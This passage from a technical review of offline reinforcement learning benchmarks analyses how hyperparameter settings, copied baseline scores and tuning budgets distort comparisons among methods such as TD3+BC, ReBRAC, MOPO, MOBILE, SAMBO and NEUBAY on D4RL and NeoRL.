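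Tuning only the penalty weight, $\beta_1$, raises TD3+BC's average score by 6.1 points. On halfcheetah-random, lowering $\beta_1$ from 0.4 to 0.001 raises the score from 2.2 to 30.1. The lower value is equivalent to an $\alpha$ of 1,000, but Fujimoto and Gu had searched only between 1 and 4.

ReBRAC's hyperparameter search was larger than TD3+BC's, but ReBRAC still scores higher when both algorithms get the same number of configurations. Tarasov and colleagues calculated the expected score of the best of five randomly chosen configurations. On locomotion, it is 74.8 for ReBRAC and 67.8 for TD3+BC. On AntMaze, it is 78.3 for ReBRAC and 15.5 for TD3+BC.

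The settings depend heavily on one another. On AntMaze, raising the discount factor does not improve TD3+BC's score, but lowering it in ReBRAC reduces the score by 54.3 points. Removing the third layer reduces it by 57.2 points, and removing layer normalisation reduces it from 75.3 to zero. ReBRAC needs all three settings to do well on AntMaze, and its gain can't sensibly be divided among them because the separate losses add up to 186.8 points, far more than its whole score.

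With larger batches, TD3+BC's locomotion score drops to 14.4. Its lack of layer normalisation cannot be the only reason, since ReBRAC without layer normalisation still scores 59.2 with the same large batches. An experimenter who had tried larger batches on TD3+BC alone would have rejected them, although they add 4.7 points to ReBRAC's score.

### The old objective with the new settings

ReBRAC without the critic penalty has TD3+BC's objective, so its row in the table shows what the older idea achieves with the newer settings.

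| Domain | TD3+BC, tuned | TD3+BC's objective, ReBRAC's settings | ReBRAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion | 71.8 | 81.1 | 80.6 |
| AntMaze | 27.9 | 72.2 | 75.3 |
| Adroit | 53.5 | 56.9 | 58.0 |
| All 36 datasets | 58.3 | 71.5 | 72.2 |

The settings account for 13.2 of the 13.9 points between tuned TD3+BC and ReBRAC, and the critic penalty accounts for the other 0.7. The spreads that Tarasov and colleagues report for each dataset imply a standard error of a little over one point for that 0.7-point difference, so the penalty could add anywhere from nothing to 3 points on average.

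For walker2d-random and antmaze-medium-diverse, the tuned value of $\beta_2$ was already zero, so removing the critic penalty should not change the scores. Yet the scores with and without the penalty are 21.3 and 19.8 on walker2d-random, and 66.2 and 57.5 on antmaze-medium-diverse. The 8.7-point gap on the AntMaze dataset is presumably due to chance, and it is larger than the penalty's apparent benefit in any domain.

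If anything, the test is slightly unfair to the old objective. Tarasov and colleagues chose $\beta_1$ together with $\beta_2$, and they describe switching off one feature while keeping the rest, so their $\beta_1$ may not be the best value for a method with no critic penalty. Searching again for $\beta_1$ without the penalty could only have improved the old objective's result.

None of this contradicts *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, which presents ReBRAC as a collection of recent design choices added to TD3+BC and states that the critic penalty plays a minor role on most problems. But when a results table later lists ReBRAC as an algorithm, a reader who looks up its formula finds two penalties with separate weights and may mistakenly conclude that these produced the high score.

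The size of the gain also depends on the code. In the CORL benchmark, ReBRAC leads TD3+BC by 49.0 points on the 12 Adroit datasets, but in this ablation it leads the default TD3+BC by only 5.7. ReBRAC scores nearly the same in both, while TD3+BC scores 10.4 in CORL and 52.3 here, supposedly with its original settings each time. Part of the reason may be that CORL uses PyTorch and this experiment used JAX.

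### Defaults that travel with a name

Jackson and colleagues list the settings of several algorithms in one table because their unified algorithm has to cover all of them. The rows below show the settings that differ most among four common baselines.

| Setting | IQL | EDAC | TD3+BC | ReBRAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 256 | 256 | 256 | 1,024 |
| Learning rate | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 0.001 |
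| Learning-rate schedule | cosine | constant | constant | constant |
| Hidden layers | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Layer normalisation | off | off | off | on |
| State normalisation | on | off | on | off |
| Number of critics | 2 | 10–50 | 2 | 2 |
| Critic estimate that the policy maximises | none | lowest | first critic's | lowest |

The ReBRAC column lists its locomotion settings, which also apply layer normalisation to the policy network, although Tarasov and colleagues describe it only for the critics. The last row shows another difference between TD3+BC and ReBRAC. Using the lower of two estimates makes the policy more cautious, but Tarasov and colleagues do not list this change among their five, and their ablation does not isolate it.

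IQL and ReBRAC differ in each of the first six rows, so comparing their default versions tests much more than their objectives. When Tarasov and colleagues compared them, they tuned IQL's own two parameters for each dataset and kept CORL's defaults for the rest. ReBRAC won by 8.3 points on locomotion, 18.5 on AntMaze and 5.2 on Adroit. ReBRAC's settings had raised the scores of TD3+BC's objective by more than these margins on locomotion and AntMaze. They might help IQL less, because it never evaluates actions outside the dataset and so needs less protection against runaway estimates. Tarasov and colleagues say that how these settings would affect IQL and CQL is an open question.

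Like default settings, search ranges can be carried over from an algorithm's original paper, as Jackson and colleagues do for each method. This gives TD3+BC values of $\alpha$ from 1 to 4, while ReBRAC's range for $\beta_1$ is equivalent to values of $\alpha$ from 1 to 2,000. Only ReBRAC's range includes the weak penalties that worked best for TD3+BC on several HalfCheetah datasets.

Jackson and colleagues argue that comparing only complete algorithms makes it impossible to judge any single feature, and that missing ablations are a common flaw in the field. With Unifloral, a researcher can change one component and keep the rest fixed. Their TD3-AWR, for example, replaces ReBRAC's cloning term and keeps its other settings, so comparing the two methods mostly tests the new term. Their model-based method MoBRAC adopts both ReBRAC's objective and its settings, so either could explain its lead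 over older model-based methods.

### The same pattern in model-based methods

Model-based methods have additional settings. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Ball and colleagues, 2021) examined three of them in MOPO: how to measure the model's uncertainty, how many models to train, and how many steps to predict ahead.

MOPO trains seven models that each predict the next state and a margin of error. It subtracts the largest of these margins, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$, from the reward. MOReL, another method from 2020, uses the largest disagreement between any two models instead. Lu and colleagues also tested the standard deviation of the whole ensemble, which reflects both the models' margins of error and their disagreement.

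To see how well each measure tracks real errors, they trained policies that exploited the model, then replayed the predicted states and actions in the simulator. On Hopper, the rank correlation with the true error was 0.73 for MOPO's measure, 0.75 for MOReL's and 0.79 for the ensemble's standard deviation. On HalfCheetah, the figures were 0.58, 0.58 and 0.61. The formulas that distinguish MOPO from MOReL therefore perform about equally well.

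The other settings interact with the choice of measure. MOPO's penalty is a maximum, so it tends to grow as models are added, and a value of $\lambda$ that suits seven models may be too strong for twelve. The MOPO paper tried only 1 and 5, both for $\lambda$ and for the number of predicted steps. It kept predictions short because errors were thought to accumulate over long ones. Lu and colleagues found that the errors in a single predicted trajectory tend to come in spikes, and that the trajectory can recover from them. Longer predictions can therefore help if the penalty on the spikes is large enough.

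They tested these findings on 12 locomotion datasets (v0).

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| MOPO, rerun with its original settings | 34.2 |
| One new configuration for all datasets | 49.0 |
| The better of two new configurations on each dataset | 57.8 |
| Automated search on each dataset | 65.2 |
| COMBO, published score | 64.1 |

The single configuration uses ten models, 20-step predictions, the ensemble's standard deviation and an automatically adjusted $\lambda$. Its gain of 14.8 points is the most useful result for someone without a simulator, because the configuration needs no tuning for each dataset, whereas MOPO's original settings were tuned that way. The automated search took about 200 GPU-hours per dataset, so its score of 65.2 is closer to an upper bound.

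On nine of the datasets, the search also replaced MOPO's uncertainty measure, which one could call a change to the algorithm. But on hopper-medium-expert it kept that measure and chose 12 models, 43-step predictions and a $\lambda$ of 39. These settings raised the score from 24.9 to 105.8, close to COMBO's 111.1, without using COMBO's penalty on value estimates.

Tuning did not close every gap. On Adroit's pen-expert data, it raised the MOPO-style method's score from 15.1 to 50.6, still well below CQL's published 107.0. Lu and colleagues suspect that the learned model predicts sparse rewards badly, which no choice of $\lambda$ would fix.

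Lu and colleagues also compared papers with their code, much as Fujimoto and Gu did. MOReL's paper describes a special state that ends a predicted trajectory when uncertainty is high, but the code omits it. The code also hard-codes the reward function, which the paper describes as learned, and uses policy network layers of 64 units instead of the paper's 32. They conclude that MOReL might outperform MOPO because of its theoretical formulation or "in spite of" it.

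Recommendations from such studies also become defaults. *Challenges and Opportunities in Offline Reinforcement Learning from Visual Observations* (2022), which introduced a benchmark with camera images, cited Lu and colleagues' results for ensemble variance in choosing its penalty. It kept only the disagreement between models and dropped the models' own error margins, which were uninformative on its tasks. Checking this was sensible because Lu and colleagues had drawn their conclusions from HalfCheetah and Hopper, with Walker2d as a held-out test.

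### Whether settings are part of the method

This distinction between objective and settings is arguably artificial, because every objective has to be trained with some network, batch size and learning rate. Layer normalisation limits runaway value estimates, which is also the purpose of CQL's penalty and SAC-N's ensemble, so calling it a setting and the others algorithms may only reflect how the papers present them. The ablations partly support this objection. ReBRAC without layer normalisation does worse on locomotion than the default TD3+BC, and TD3+BC's performance collapses with ReBRAC's batch size. Requiring identical settings for every method would therefore produce some very weak baselines.

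The objection is right for someone choosing software. If ReBRAC works and TD3+BC does not, it hardly matters to them which line of code is responsible. Jackson and colleagues also define a method as an algorithm together with a fixed range for each hyperparameter.

But if an algorithm's definition includes its settings, it must also include a rule for choosing them, and ReBRAC's settings vary by domain. Its AntMaze score falls from 75.3 to 41.0 with the batch size it uses for locomotion, and to 21.0 with the locomotion discount factor. A sparse reward is a good reason to raise the discount factor on a new task. Batch size has no comparable guide, and Tarasov and colleagues write that its benefits and limits are not fully understood, so someone with a new robot and no simulator would have to guess the batch size.

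The objection also fails when a paper makes a claim about causes. A higher score for the whole method doesn't show that penalising the critic improves offline learning, because only an experiment that changes the penalty alone can support that claim. A team that already runs TD3+BC could believe the claim, add a critic penalty and gain little, when a third layer and layer normalisation might have helped much more.

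### Crossing objectives with settings

Separating the effect of the objective from the effect of the settings requires all four combinations of the two objectives and two sets of settings, but only three are available for TD3+BC and ReBRAC.

| | TD3+BC's settings | ReBRAC's settings |
|---|---|---|
| Policy penalty only | 58.3 | 71.5 |
| Policy and critic penalties | not run | 72.2 |

In the right-hand column, the critic penalty adds 0.7 points under the new settings. The empty cell would show what it adds under the old ones. If that score were 59, the penalty would add little under either. If it were 66, the penalty would add nearly 8 points under the old settings, and its small effect under the new ones would mean that layer normalisation and deeper networks had already solved the same problem. Tarasov and colleagues added four of their changes to TD3+BC separately, but the critic penalty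 was not one of them.

Fujimoto and Gu tested CQL's new objective with the old settings by removing its implementation changes. Scores dropped, which shows that CQL's penalty alone did not explain its results. Fujimoto and Gu did not run soft actor-critic with CQL's settings and no penalty. That version would very likely fail, as ReBRAC does without its policy penalty, but running it would show how much the settings achieve alone.

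Each cell needs its own search over the penalty weights, with the same number of configurations, because the best weight may change with the settings. The settings should stay fixed within each column. Otherwise, a large search could find new settings for one objective and not the other, which would bring back the original problem. For a new method, the most informative single addition is usually a run of the older objective with the new settings. The code for this run already exists, and a good result would undercut the claim for the new method most directly.

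Filling the missing ReBRAC cell would take little compute. Searching 20 weight combinations on each locomotion and Adroit dataset and 16 on each AntMaze dataset, with four seeds per combination, requires 2,784 training runs. Jackson and colleagues' implementation trains ReBRAC for a million steps in 6.8 minutes, so the search would take a little over 300 GPU-hours, or about two weeks on one GPU.

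## Copied scores in NeoRL and D4RL tables

Many papers copy most of their baseline scores from earlier papers instead of running the baselines themselves. This can save weeks of computation, but each copied score depends on the training length, settings and data used to produce it. On NeoRL's nine locomotion datasets, MOBILE's total is 546.5 when copied from its own paper and 456.4 in the million-step rerun by Qiao and colleagues. ROMI's total is 472.2, so it ranks above MOBILE in the table that uses the rerun and below it in the table that uses the copied score.

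### The first NeoRL baselines

Qin and colleagues had no earlier NeoRL scores to copy. They avoided the public code for existing methods, which they found too tied to individual projects, and wrote their own versions with a shared interface. Besides behavior cloning, CQL and MOPO, they implemented BCQ and PLAS, two model-free methods that learn to generate actions like the recorded ones and keep the policy close to them. They also implemented MB-PPO, which runs a standard online algorithm inside a learned model, and tested it with and without a penalty for departing from the cloned policy.

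Qin and colleagues checked the code by running four of the methods on D4RL's three medium locomotion datasets with the settings recommended in the original papers. Most returns were close to the published ones, but BCQ's return on hopper-medium was 1,020, compared with a published 1,752, and MOPO's on walker2d-medium was 1,268, compared with 644. They mark both differences as significant, yet describe the implementations as matching. The check also used only medium-quality data, so it could have missed a fault that appears on narrower data.

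The training runs were short by later standards. MOPO, BCQ and PLAS trained for 200,000 steps. CQL trained for 300,000, a tenth of the number used in the original CQL experiments, because a full run took too long. For each task, Qin and colleagues searched a grid of settings (16 combinations for MOPO, for example), ran the final policies in the simulator for 1,000 episodes each, and kept the best.

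The 2021 preprint covers 51 tasks. The next table shows how often each method beat behavior cloning and how often it beat the noise-free version of the policy that collected the data.

| Method | Beat cloning | Beat the noise-free policy |
|---|---|---|
| CQL | 84% | 88% |
| MB-PPO with penalty | 57% | 65% |
| PLAS | 55% | 61% |
| BCQ | 45% | 43% |
| MB-PPO without penalty | 29% | 29% |
| MOPO | 25% | 24% |

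Across the six rows, the more complex method did worse than cloning in 153 of 306 cases. In a test based on each method's average rank, only CQL was significantly better than cloning, and MOPO was significantly worse. But MOPO beat cloning on all six low- and medium-quality HalfCheetah tasks.

The policy that collected the data is harder to beat when it runs without the noise added during collection. Trained on 999 high-quality HalfCheetah trajectories, CQL scored 9,346, which is 1,510 more than the noisy policy but only 326 more than the noise-free one. MB-PPO with the penalty beat the noisy policy on 78 percent of tasks and the noise-free one on 65 percent.

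All these results come from settings chosen by testing policies in the simulator. Qin and colleagues also tried choosing among Walker2d policies without the simulator, using fitted Q evaluation. This method trains a new value function on the fixed data for each finished policy, then ranks the policies by their average estimated value. Among policies from the second half of training, the estimated and true rankings had an average correlation of −0.005. On a scale where the worst candidate scores 0 and the best scores 1, the top-ranked policy averaged 0.09, while a random choice would have averaged 0.43. The estimates also tended to explode, so Qin and colleagues capped them. A user without a simulator could therefore expect much worse results than those in the table.

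### Two editions of the same scores

Later papers copy NeoRL scores and cite the 2022 version as their source, but these scores do not match the 2021 preprint. The next table compares the copied totals over the nine locomotion datasets with totals calculated by normalising the preprint's returns for 999 trajectories.

| Method | 2021 preprint | As copied in later papers |
|---|---|---|
| Noise-free policy | 432.4 | not copied |
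| Cloning | 433.1 | 408.7 |
| CQL | 530.7 | 504.6 |
| MOPO | 210.8 | 256.5 |

Scores on some single datasets changed more than the totals. MOPO's score on high-quality HalfCheetah data is 25.1 when computed from the preprint's returns and 65.9 in later tables, while its score on low-quality Hopper data drops from 30.8 to 6.2. A paper that copies MOPO's NeoRL score therefore has to state which edition it used.

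The later NeoRL tables in the ROMI, SAMBO and NEUBAY papers omit the noise-free policy, although Qin and colleagues had argued that it was the right comparison. Based on the preprint's returns, ROMI's total is only about 40 points higher than the noise-free policy's, or 4.4 per dataset. On high-quality Walker2d data, NEUBAY scores 62.7 and the noise-free policy about 69. NEUBAY's runs vary enough there that chance could explain the gap, but a company would want to know that the new policy may be no better than the one it already has.

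### How published scores decide who gets compared

*SAMBO-RL* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2024) takes most of the scores in its NeoRL table, where it evaluates the model-based method SAMBO, from two other papers. The scores for behavior cloning, CQL and MOPO come from the NeoRL paper, and those for TD3+BC, EDAC and MOBILE come from the MOBILE paper. The table omits COMBO, RAMBO and a transformer-based method because neither their original papers nor the NeoRL paper reported NeoRL scores for them, and finding suitable settings would have taken too much computation.

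Qiao and colleagues left Count-MORL out of ROMI's NeoRL table for a similar reason. They did run RAMBO, however, and Ni and colleagues later copied COMBO scores from the paper on another method, MoDAP. A baseline's inclusion in a NeoRL table thus depends partly on whether someone has already published a score for it. An early baseline with an easily copied score can stay in tables for years while a stronger method without one is left out. MOPO's total of 256.5 is one such early score, and it is easy to beat, at 176 points below the noise-free policy's total.

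Luo and colleagues copied scores for MOBILE and also ran its official code. They report both sets, which can be compared with the scores from Qiao and colleagues' rerun.

| NeoRL dataset | MOBILE, published | Rerun, SAMBO paper | Rerun, ROMI paper (1M steps) | SAMBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah-low | 54.7 | 54.8 | 38.9 | 39.8 |
| Hopper-low | 17.4 | 18.2 | 18.1 | 19.4 |
| Walker2d-low | 37.6 | 23.7 | 39.0 | 46.1 |
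| HalfCheetah-medium | 77.8 | 79.0 | 55.6 | 62.5 |
| Hopper-medium | 51.1 | 43.4 | 47.3 | 67.6 |
| Walker2d-medium | 62.2 | 60.1 | 51.4 | 63.4 |
| HalfCheetah-high | 83.0 | 71.8 | 69.4 | 71.6 |
| Hopper-high | 87.8 | 42.3 | 65.0 | 93.9 |
| Walker2d-high | 74.9 | 71.9 | 71.7 | 79.2 |
| Total | 546.5 | 465.2 | 456.4 | 543.5 |

SAMBO leads MOBILE by 78.3 points using MOBILE's rerun scores but trails by 3.0 using its published scores. SAMBO wins on the same six datasets either way, so the choice mainly affects the margins. More than half of the drop from MOBILE's published scores to its rerun scores comes from Hopper-high, where the published runs had a standard deviation of 26.0. Chance may have raised the published average there or lowered the rerun score.

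The two reruns have similar totals, but MOBILE falls short of its published scores on different datasets in each. On HalfCheetah-low and HalfCheetah-medium, Luo and colleagues nearly reproduced the published scores, so those scores are achievable with the official code. The million-step rerun fell 15.8 and 22.2 points below the published scores on the same datasets. Something specific to that rerun, such as its shorter training, therefore explains the gap better than inflated published scores would.

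SAMBO's own row also mixes training lengths. Luo and colleagues list three million steps as the general setting, but stopped at one million on NeoRL's HalfCheetah datasets to prevent a possible decline in performance. Stopping early is reasonable, but this choice depends on knowing how performance changes after a million steps, which normally requires the simulator.

### The NEUBAY table, column by column

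Ni and colleagues introduced NEUBAY, which trains a policy on long trajectories from a learned model without penalizing uncertainty. Their NeoRL table compares 13 methods, but they ran only NEUBAY and copied the scores for the other 12 from sources listed in an appendix. For several baselines, they give training lengths only for D4RL, and the lengths on NeoRL may have been different.

| Method | Source of the scores | Training steps | NeoRL average |
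|---|---|---|---|
| VIPO | its own paper | 3M on D4RL | 73.3 |
| ScorePen | its own paper | not listed | 66.9 |
| NEUBAY | new runs | 2M | 64.7 |
| ADMPO | its own paper | 3M on D4RL | 64.0 |
| LEQ | its own paper | 1M on D4RL | 63.6 |
| MOBILE | its own paper | 3M on D4RL | 60.7 |
| MoDAP | its own paper | not listed | 59.7 |
| CQL | NeoRL paper | 300,000 in the preprint | 56.1 |
| ROMI | its own paper | 1M | 52.5 |
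| EDAC | MOBILE paper | not listed | 50.7 |
| COMBO | MoDAP paper | not listed | 49.0 |
| MOPO | NeoRL paper | 200,000 in the preprint | 28.5 |

The thirteenth method, MAPLE, has scores for only six datasets and so no average.

The evaluation rules differ too. Ni and colleagues used six seeds and tested each final policy for 20 episodes. Qiao and colleagues used five seeds for ROMI, and Qin and colleagues tested each policy for 1,000 episodes. Ni and colleagues do not list the number of seeds or episodes for the other columns, or say whether each column contains last or best scores.

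The comparison between ROMI and MOBILE is the least reliable result in this table. ROMI trails MOBILE by 74.3 points in total here but leads by 15.8 in its own paper, even though ROMI's score is the same in both. The table compares ROMI's scores after one million steps with MOBILE's published scores, which probably come from longer runs. The comparison with CQL also reverses, from a 5.9-point lead for ROMI over CQL's million-step rerun to a 32.4-point deficit against the copied CQL scores.

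If the copied CQL scores come from runs as short as those in the preprint, training length cannot explain the difference, because CQL would have scored higher with fewer steps. Qin and colleagues chose CQL's settings for each dataset by testing policies in the simulator, whereas Qiao and colleagues report no such search for CQL. The copied scores may come from a better-tuned version.

The same comparison is possible for four baselines.

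| Method | Copied total | Million-step rerun, ROMI paper | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOBILE | 546.5 | 456.4 | −90.1 |
| CQL | 504.6 | 466.3 | −38.3 |
| EDAC | 456.6 | 434.1 | −22.5 |
| MOPO | 256.5 | 258.1 | +1.6 |

ROMI has the highest total in its own table, but it would rank behind MOBILE and CQL with the copied scores. Neither ranking is the true one, because each column of totals comes from a different combination of training length and tuning.

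MOPO's last place is better supported. Two groups used different code and training lengths and got nearly the same total. Both may have used weak settings, since Lu and colleagues showed how much better settings improve MOPO on D4RL, but MOPO with roughly its original settings clearly does badly on NeoRL.

VIPO's lead over NEUBAY is also too large to be seed noise. VIPO's total is 77.2 points higher, while NEUBAY's has a standard error of about 13 points, calculated from the spreads that Ni and colleagues report. But VIPO may have trained for a million more steps, so the result compares the two methods as published and doesn't show that VIPO would lead with equal training. ScorePen, ADMPO and LEQ are all within 20 points of NEUBAY's total, and a few new seeds could change their order. Their training lengths probably differed too, with LEQ trained for half as many steps as NEUBAY and ADMPO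 for one and a half times as many.

Each NEUBAY update uses sequences totaling 2,048 time steps, while each SAMBO update uses 256 transitions. NEUBAY's world model is an ensemble of 100 networks, compared with five for SAMBO.

### Copied spreads and significance tests

Ni and colleagues highlight every method whose score does not differ significantly from the best one on a dataset. They use Welch's t-test, which needs each method's mean, standard deviation and number of seeds. The mean can be copied reliably from another paper, but the figure after "±" can be a standard deviation in one paper and a standard error in another. With four seeds, the standard error is half the standard deviation, so mistaking it for the standard deviation would make a method look twice as consistent as it is.

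The printed spreads differ enough between methods to be worth checking. VIPO's are between 0.1 and 1.0 on all nine NeoRL datasets, whereas MOBILE, LEQ and NEUBAY each have at least one above 19. VIPO may really be that consistent, but a reader can't confirm it from a copied table, and VIPO's highlighted wins depend partly on these spreads.

Ni and colleagues also had to decide which version of a baseline to copy. For MoDAP on Hopper-high, they used an improved score from a run with more models. For MAPLE on D4RL, they chose a variant with 142 models instead of the default 14, to match NEUBAY's 100 more closely. Choosing the stronger version makes the test of their own method harder. However, MoDAP's column now combines two configurations, so no single version of MoDAP produced its average.

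Ni and colleagues' D4RL locomotion table also compares methods trained for different lengths. VIPO leads with an average of 83.6 after three million steps, and SUMO, another model-based method, is next with 81.5 after one million. They know that the lengths differ and keep the published numbers because they consider this "the most faithful comparison with previously published results". This does preserve the training length chosen for each method, but someone with time for only a million steps can't tell from the table whether VIPO or SUMO is the better choice.

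### AntMaze: one method averages 0.0 and 28.9

Ni and colleagues' AntMaze table has two columns for MOBILE. One comes from the LEQ paper and shows 0.0 on all six datasets. The other comes from the ADMPO paper, where MOBILE was tuned differently, and averages 28.9. NEUBAY's six scores also average 28.9, so it leads MOBILE by 28.9 points on the LEQ paper's scores and ties with it on the ADMPO paper's.

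Ni and colleagues made the better decision by printing both columns, because the LEQ paper's column alone would not have shown that MOBILE can solve any of these mazes. On medium-play, for example, the second version scores 64.6, higher than any other method in the table, though the table marks LEQ's 58.8 as the best score.

The six scores printed for ROMI (70.3, 32.8, 51.3, 30.1, 0.0 and 6.4) average 31.8, but the table gives 31.1. Either one of the scores or the average is wrong, and Ni and colleagues may have copied an average that already contained the mistake. ROMI's rank is the same with either average, behind ADMPO at 37.7 and ahead of MOBILE and NEUBAY, both at 28.9. Later papers that copy the average could repeat the mistake.

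AntMaze scores also depend on what information a method is given in advance. NEUBAY uses the true rule for when an episode ends. On AntMaze, an episode ends early only when the robot reaches the goal, so the rule reveals where the reward is. Ni and colleagues say this is why they compare NEUBAY only with methods reported in the LEQ and ADMPO papers, which use the same rule. Yet their table also includes ROMI's scores, copied from the ROMI paper, and they do not say whether ROMI was given the same information.

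### Scores from different versions of D4RL

Copying scores becomes riskier when the benchmark has changed. The name "hopper-medium", for example, doesn't show which version of the dataset was used. TD3+BC's published score on hopper-medium is 99.5 for v0, while Luo and colleagues cite 59.3 from Fujimoto and Gu's paper for v2. SAMBO scores 99.7 on v2, which puts it 40.4 points ahead of TD3+BC's v2 score. A table that mistakenly used the v0 score would shrink that lead to 0.2 points.

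The error can also favour the new method. In their D4RL table, Luo and colleagues list MOPO's original v0 scores beside v2 scores from *OfflineRL-Kit* and label both sets.

| Method and data | Total, 12 locomotion datasets | SAMBO's lead |
|---|---|---|
| MOPO, v0, original scores | 440.0 | 470.0 |
| MOPO, v2, *OfflineRL-Kit* | 814.0 | 96.0 |
| SAMBO, v2 | 910.0 | – |

A paper that copied only the first row would report nearly five times the lead. The data version is probably not the only cause of this 374-point gap, because the code and settings also changed. When Lu and colleagues searched for better MOPO settings on twelve v0 datasets, their best configurations averaged 65.2. MOPO's v2 scores in *OfflineRL-Kit* average 67.8. Better tuning alone can therefore raise MOPO's v0 scores to about the level of its v2 scores. Isolating the effect of the data version would require running the same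 MOPO code with the same settings on both versions.

COMBO's scores have no clear version label in the SAMBO table. Luo and colleagues say that the other copied scores come from v2 data, but for COMBO they say only that they had to use the published results because no source code was available from its developers. Lu and colleagues had earlier put published COMBO scores in a table of v0 results. Without a label, readers cannot tell whether either comparison used matching data.

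### Errors made while copying

EDAC's score on hopper-medium-replay is 110.0 in the SAMBO paper and 101.0 in the NEUBAY paper. The SAMBO paper cites the original EDAC paper as its source, and the NEUBAY paper cites the MOBILE paper. The two papers agree on EDAC's other eleven scores, so somebody probably swapped two digits. The SAMBO table marks 110.0 as the best result on that dataset. If 101.0 is right, MOBILE has the best score with 103.9, and SAMBO rises from third to second. An error that lowered SAMBO's rank in its own paper is unlikely to be deliberate.

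RAMBO's scores on halfcheetah-medium and halfcheetah-medium-replay seem to be swapped in the NEUBAY paper. It lists 68.9 on medium and 77.6 on medium-replay, whereas the SAMBO paper lists 77.9 and 68.7, and Qiao and colleagues got 76.2 and 69.7 when they ran RAMBO themselves. A swap would not affect the average, but it would reverse any conclusion about which kind of data RAMBO does better on.

The RAMBO scores also differ beyond this exchange, although both papers say they took them from the original publication. On walker2d-random, one has 0.0 and the other 11.5. There may be more than one set of original published results for RAMBO, as there is for CQL, and a citation to the paper alone would not show which set was copied.

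Readers can easily find such mistakes by comparing several tables, but few do. Once a paper prints a wrong number, the next paper may copy it instead of using the original source. NEUBAY's NeoRL table takes its scores for two baselines from a third method's paper.

### The case for copying

The most obvious argument for copying scores is that rerunning baselines takes a lot of computation. Qin and colleagues used 64 GPUs and hundreds of processor cores to train and evaluate theirs. NEUBAY's world model takes about six hours to train for each seed on halfcheetah-medium-expert, so anyone rerunning it on many datasets would need hundreds of GPU-hours before training a single policy. Ni and colleagues reduce the compute needed by releasing trained world models, but few other papers do the same. If every new method had to rerun a dozen baselines, small research groups could hardly publish on these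 benchmarks.

Copied scores also come from people who wanted the method to do well. MOBILE's authors had a strong incentive to find good settings for it, while researchers proposing a rival method have little reason to spend weeks tuning it. The reruns above are consistent with this concern, since three of four baselines did worse in the ROMI paper than in the sources that later authors copied. Even without bad faith, a library's default settings and a shorter run are enough to weaken a baseline.

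Copying also keeps a method's score stable across papers. If each group reruns MOBILE and gets a different number, readers have to decide which one to believe. If every paper copies the published score, new methods are at least compared against the same number, and a method that beats it has beaten MOBILE as its authors presented it.

### The case against copying

A copied score may reflect luck or heavy tuning in the simulator. Authors who tune their own method on final test performance report the best configuration they found, so copying their score into a later paper makes the comparison harder for the new method. If someone else ran the method, as with MOPO on NeoRL or MOBILE on AntMaze, the copied score may be far below what the method can reach.

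Copied scores also rarely come with the baseline's scores at other step counts, or with the results of individual runs, which are needed to compute confidence intervals and performance profiles.

The most serious objection to copied scores is that they cannot show why one method wins. If ROMI and MOBILE differ in training length, codebase, seeds and tuning as well as in algorithm, the difference between their scores cannot be attributed to the algorithm alone. Rerunning both in one codebase removes some of these differences. It can introduce others, such as settings chosen for a longer run, but researchers can at least identify and test them.

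### Labelled origins and selected reruns

These arguments support copying scores for some baselines and rerunning others. A baseline that trails the new method by 30 points per dataset would probably still trail after a rerun, so a clearly labelled copied score is enough. Rerunning is easier to justify for the two or three baselines that score close to the new method or above it, because those comparisons determine whether the new method can be called the best.

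For each copied score, the label should give the paper and edition, the dataset version, the number of steps and seeds, whether the score is the last or the best, and what the spread means. Ni and colleagues give part of this in their appendix. More readers would see a marker beside each method's name in the table, since few will look up whether two adjacent columns come from runs of one and three million steps.

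The rerun should first use the original paper's settings and training length. If it reproduces the published score, researchers can change the budget and attribute any difference to that change. If it doesn't, they should report both scores, as Luo and colleagues did for MOBILE, and look for the cause before drawing conclusions from the lower one.

When the reason for a difference between two reported scores for the same algorithm is unknown, it is safer to claim an improvement only over the higher one. SAMBO would then beat MOBILE on six of the nine NeoRL datasets but would not have a higher total. ROMI could claim a higher NeoRL total than MOBILE at one million steps with the settings used in that rerun, but would have to add that MOBILE's published total is 74.3 points higher than ROMI's.

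## Counting the cost of tuning: the Unifloral protocol

A comparison of two methods can be unfair even if they share a codebase, a dataset and a number of training steps, because researchers may have tried more configurations of one method in the real environment. Suppose both methods' scores follow the same normal distribution across configurations, with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10. If researchers try three configurations of one method and 30 of the other, and report the best score of each, they should expect about 68 and 80, a 12-point gap due entirely to the number of configurations tried.

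In a simulator, the larger search costs only computing time, but on a real power network every extra configuration costs money or adds risk.

### Expected online performance

Kurenkov and Kolesnikov (2021), in *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work*, proposed reporting a method's score as a function of how many policies a user can afford to test. Both later helped to write CORL and the ReBRAC paper. Their measure, expected online performance, is the expected score of the best of $b$ policies, each trained with a randomly chosen configuration. Researchers who have already trained and tested $N$ policies, with scores $V_1 \le \dots \le V_N$, can estimate it without any further training:

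$$\hat\theta_b = \sum_{i=1}^{N} V_i\left[\left(\frac{i}{N}\right)^b - \left(\frac{i-1}{N}\right)^b\right]$$

The bracketed term is the probability that $V_i$ is the highest of $b$ random draws. For example, with four policies and two draws, the top policy is drawn at least once with probability $1 - (3/4)^2 = 7/16$.

Suppose method A has four configurations that score 50, 55, 60 and 65, while method B's score 10, 20, 50 and 90.

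| Policies tested | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.5 | 42.5 |
| 2 | 60.6 | 59.4 |
| 3 | 62.2 | 69.2 |
| All four configurations | 65 | 90 |

A paper that reports only the best configuration would put B 25 points ahead, but a user who can test only one or two policies should choose A. The last row is the plain maximum. For four draws, the formula gives B only 75.4 because the same configuration can be drawn more than once.

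Kurenkov and Kolesnikov applied the measure to the scores that Qin and colleagues released with NeoRL. The next table shows the expected returns on Hopper. It includes two methods not yet discussed, CRR, which is model-free, and BREMEN, which is model-based.

| Method | 1 policy | 2 policies | 4 policies | 8 policies | Final | Configurations tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 1,794 | 2,057 | – | – | 2,179 | 3 |
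| CQL | 1,773 | 1,954 | 2,161 | 2,391 | 2,832 | 30 |
| PLAS | 1,475 | 1,833 | 2,096 | 2,316 | 2,507 | 15 |
| BCQ | 1,325 | 1,605 | 1,826 | 1,986 | 2,062 | 12 |
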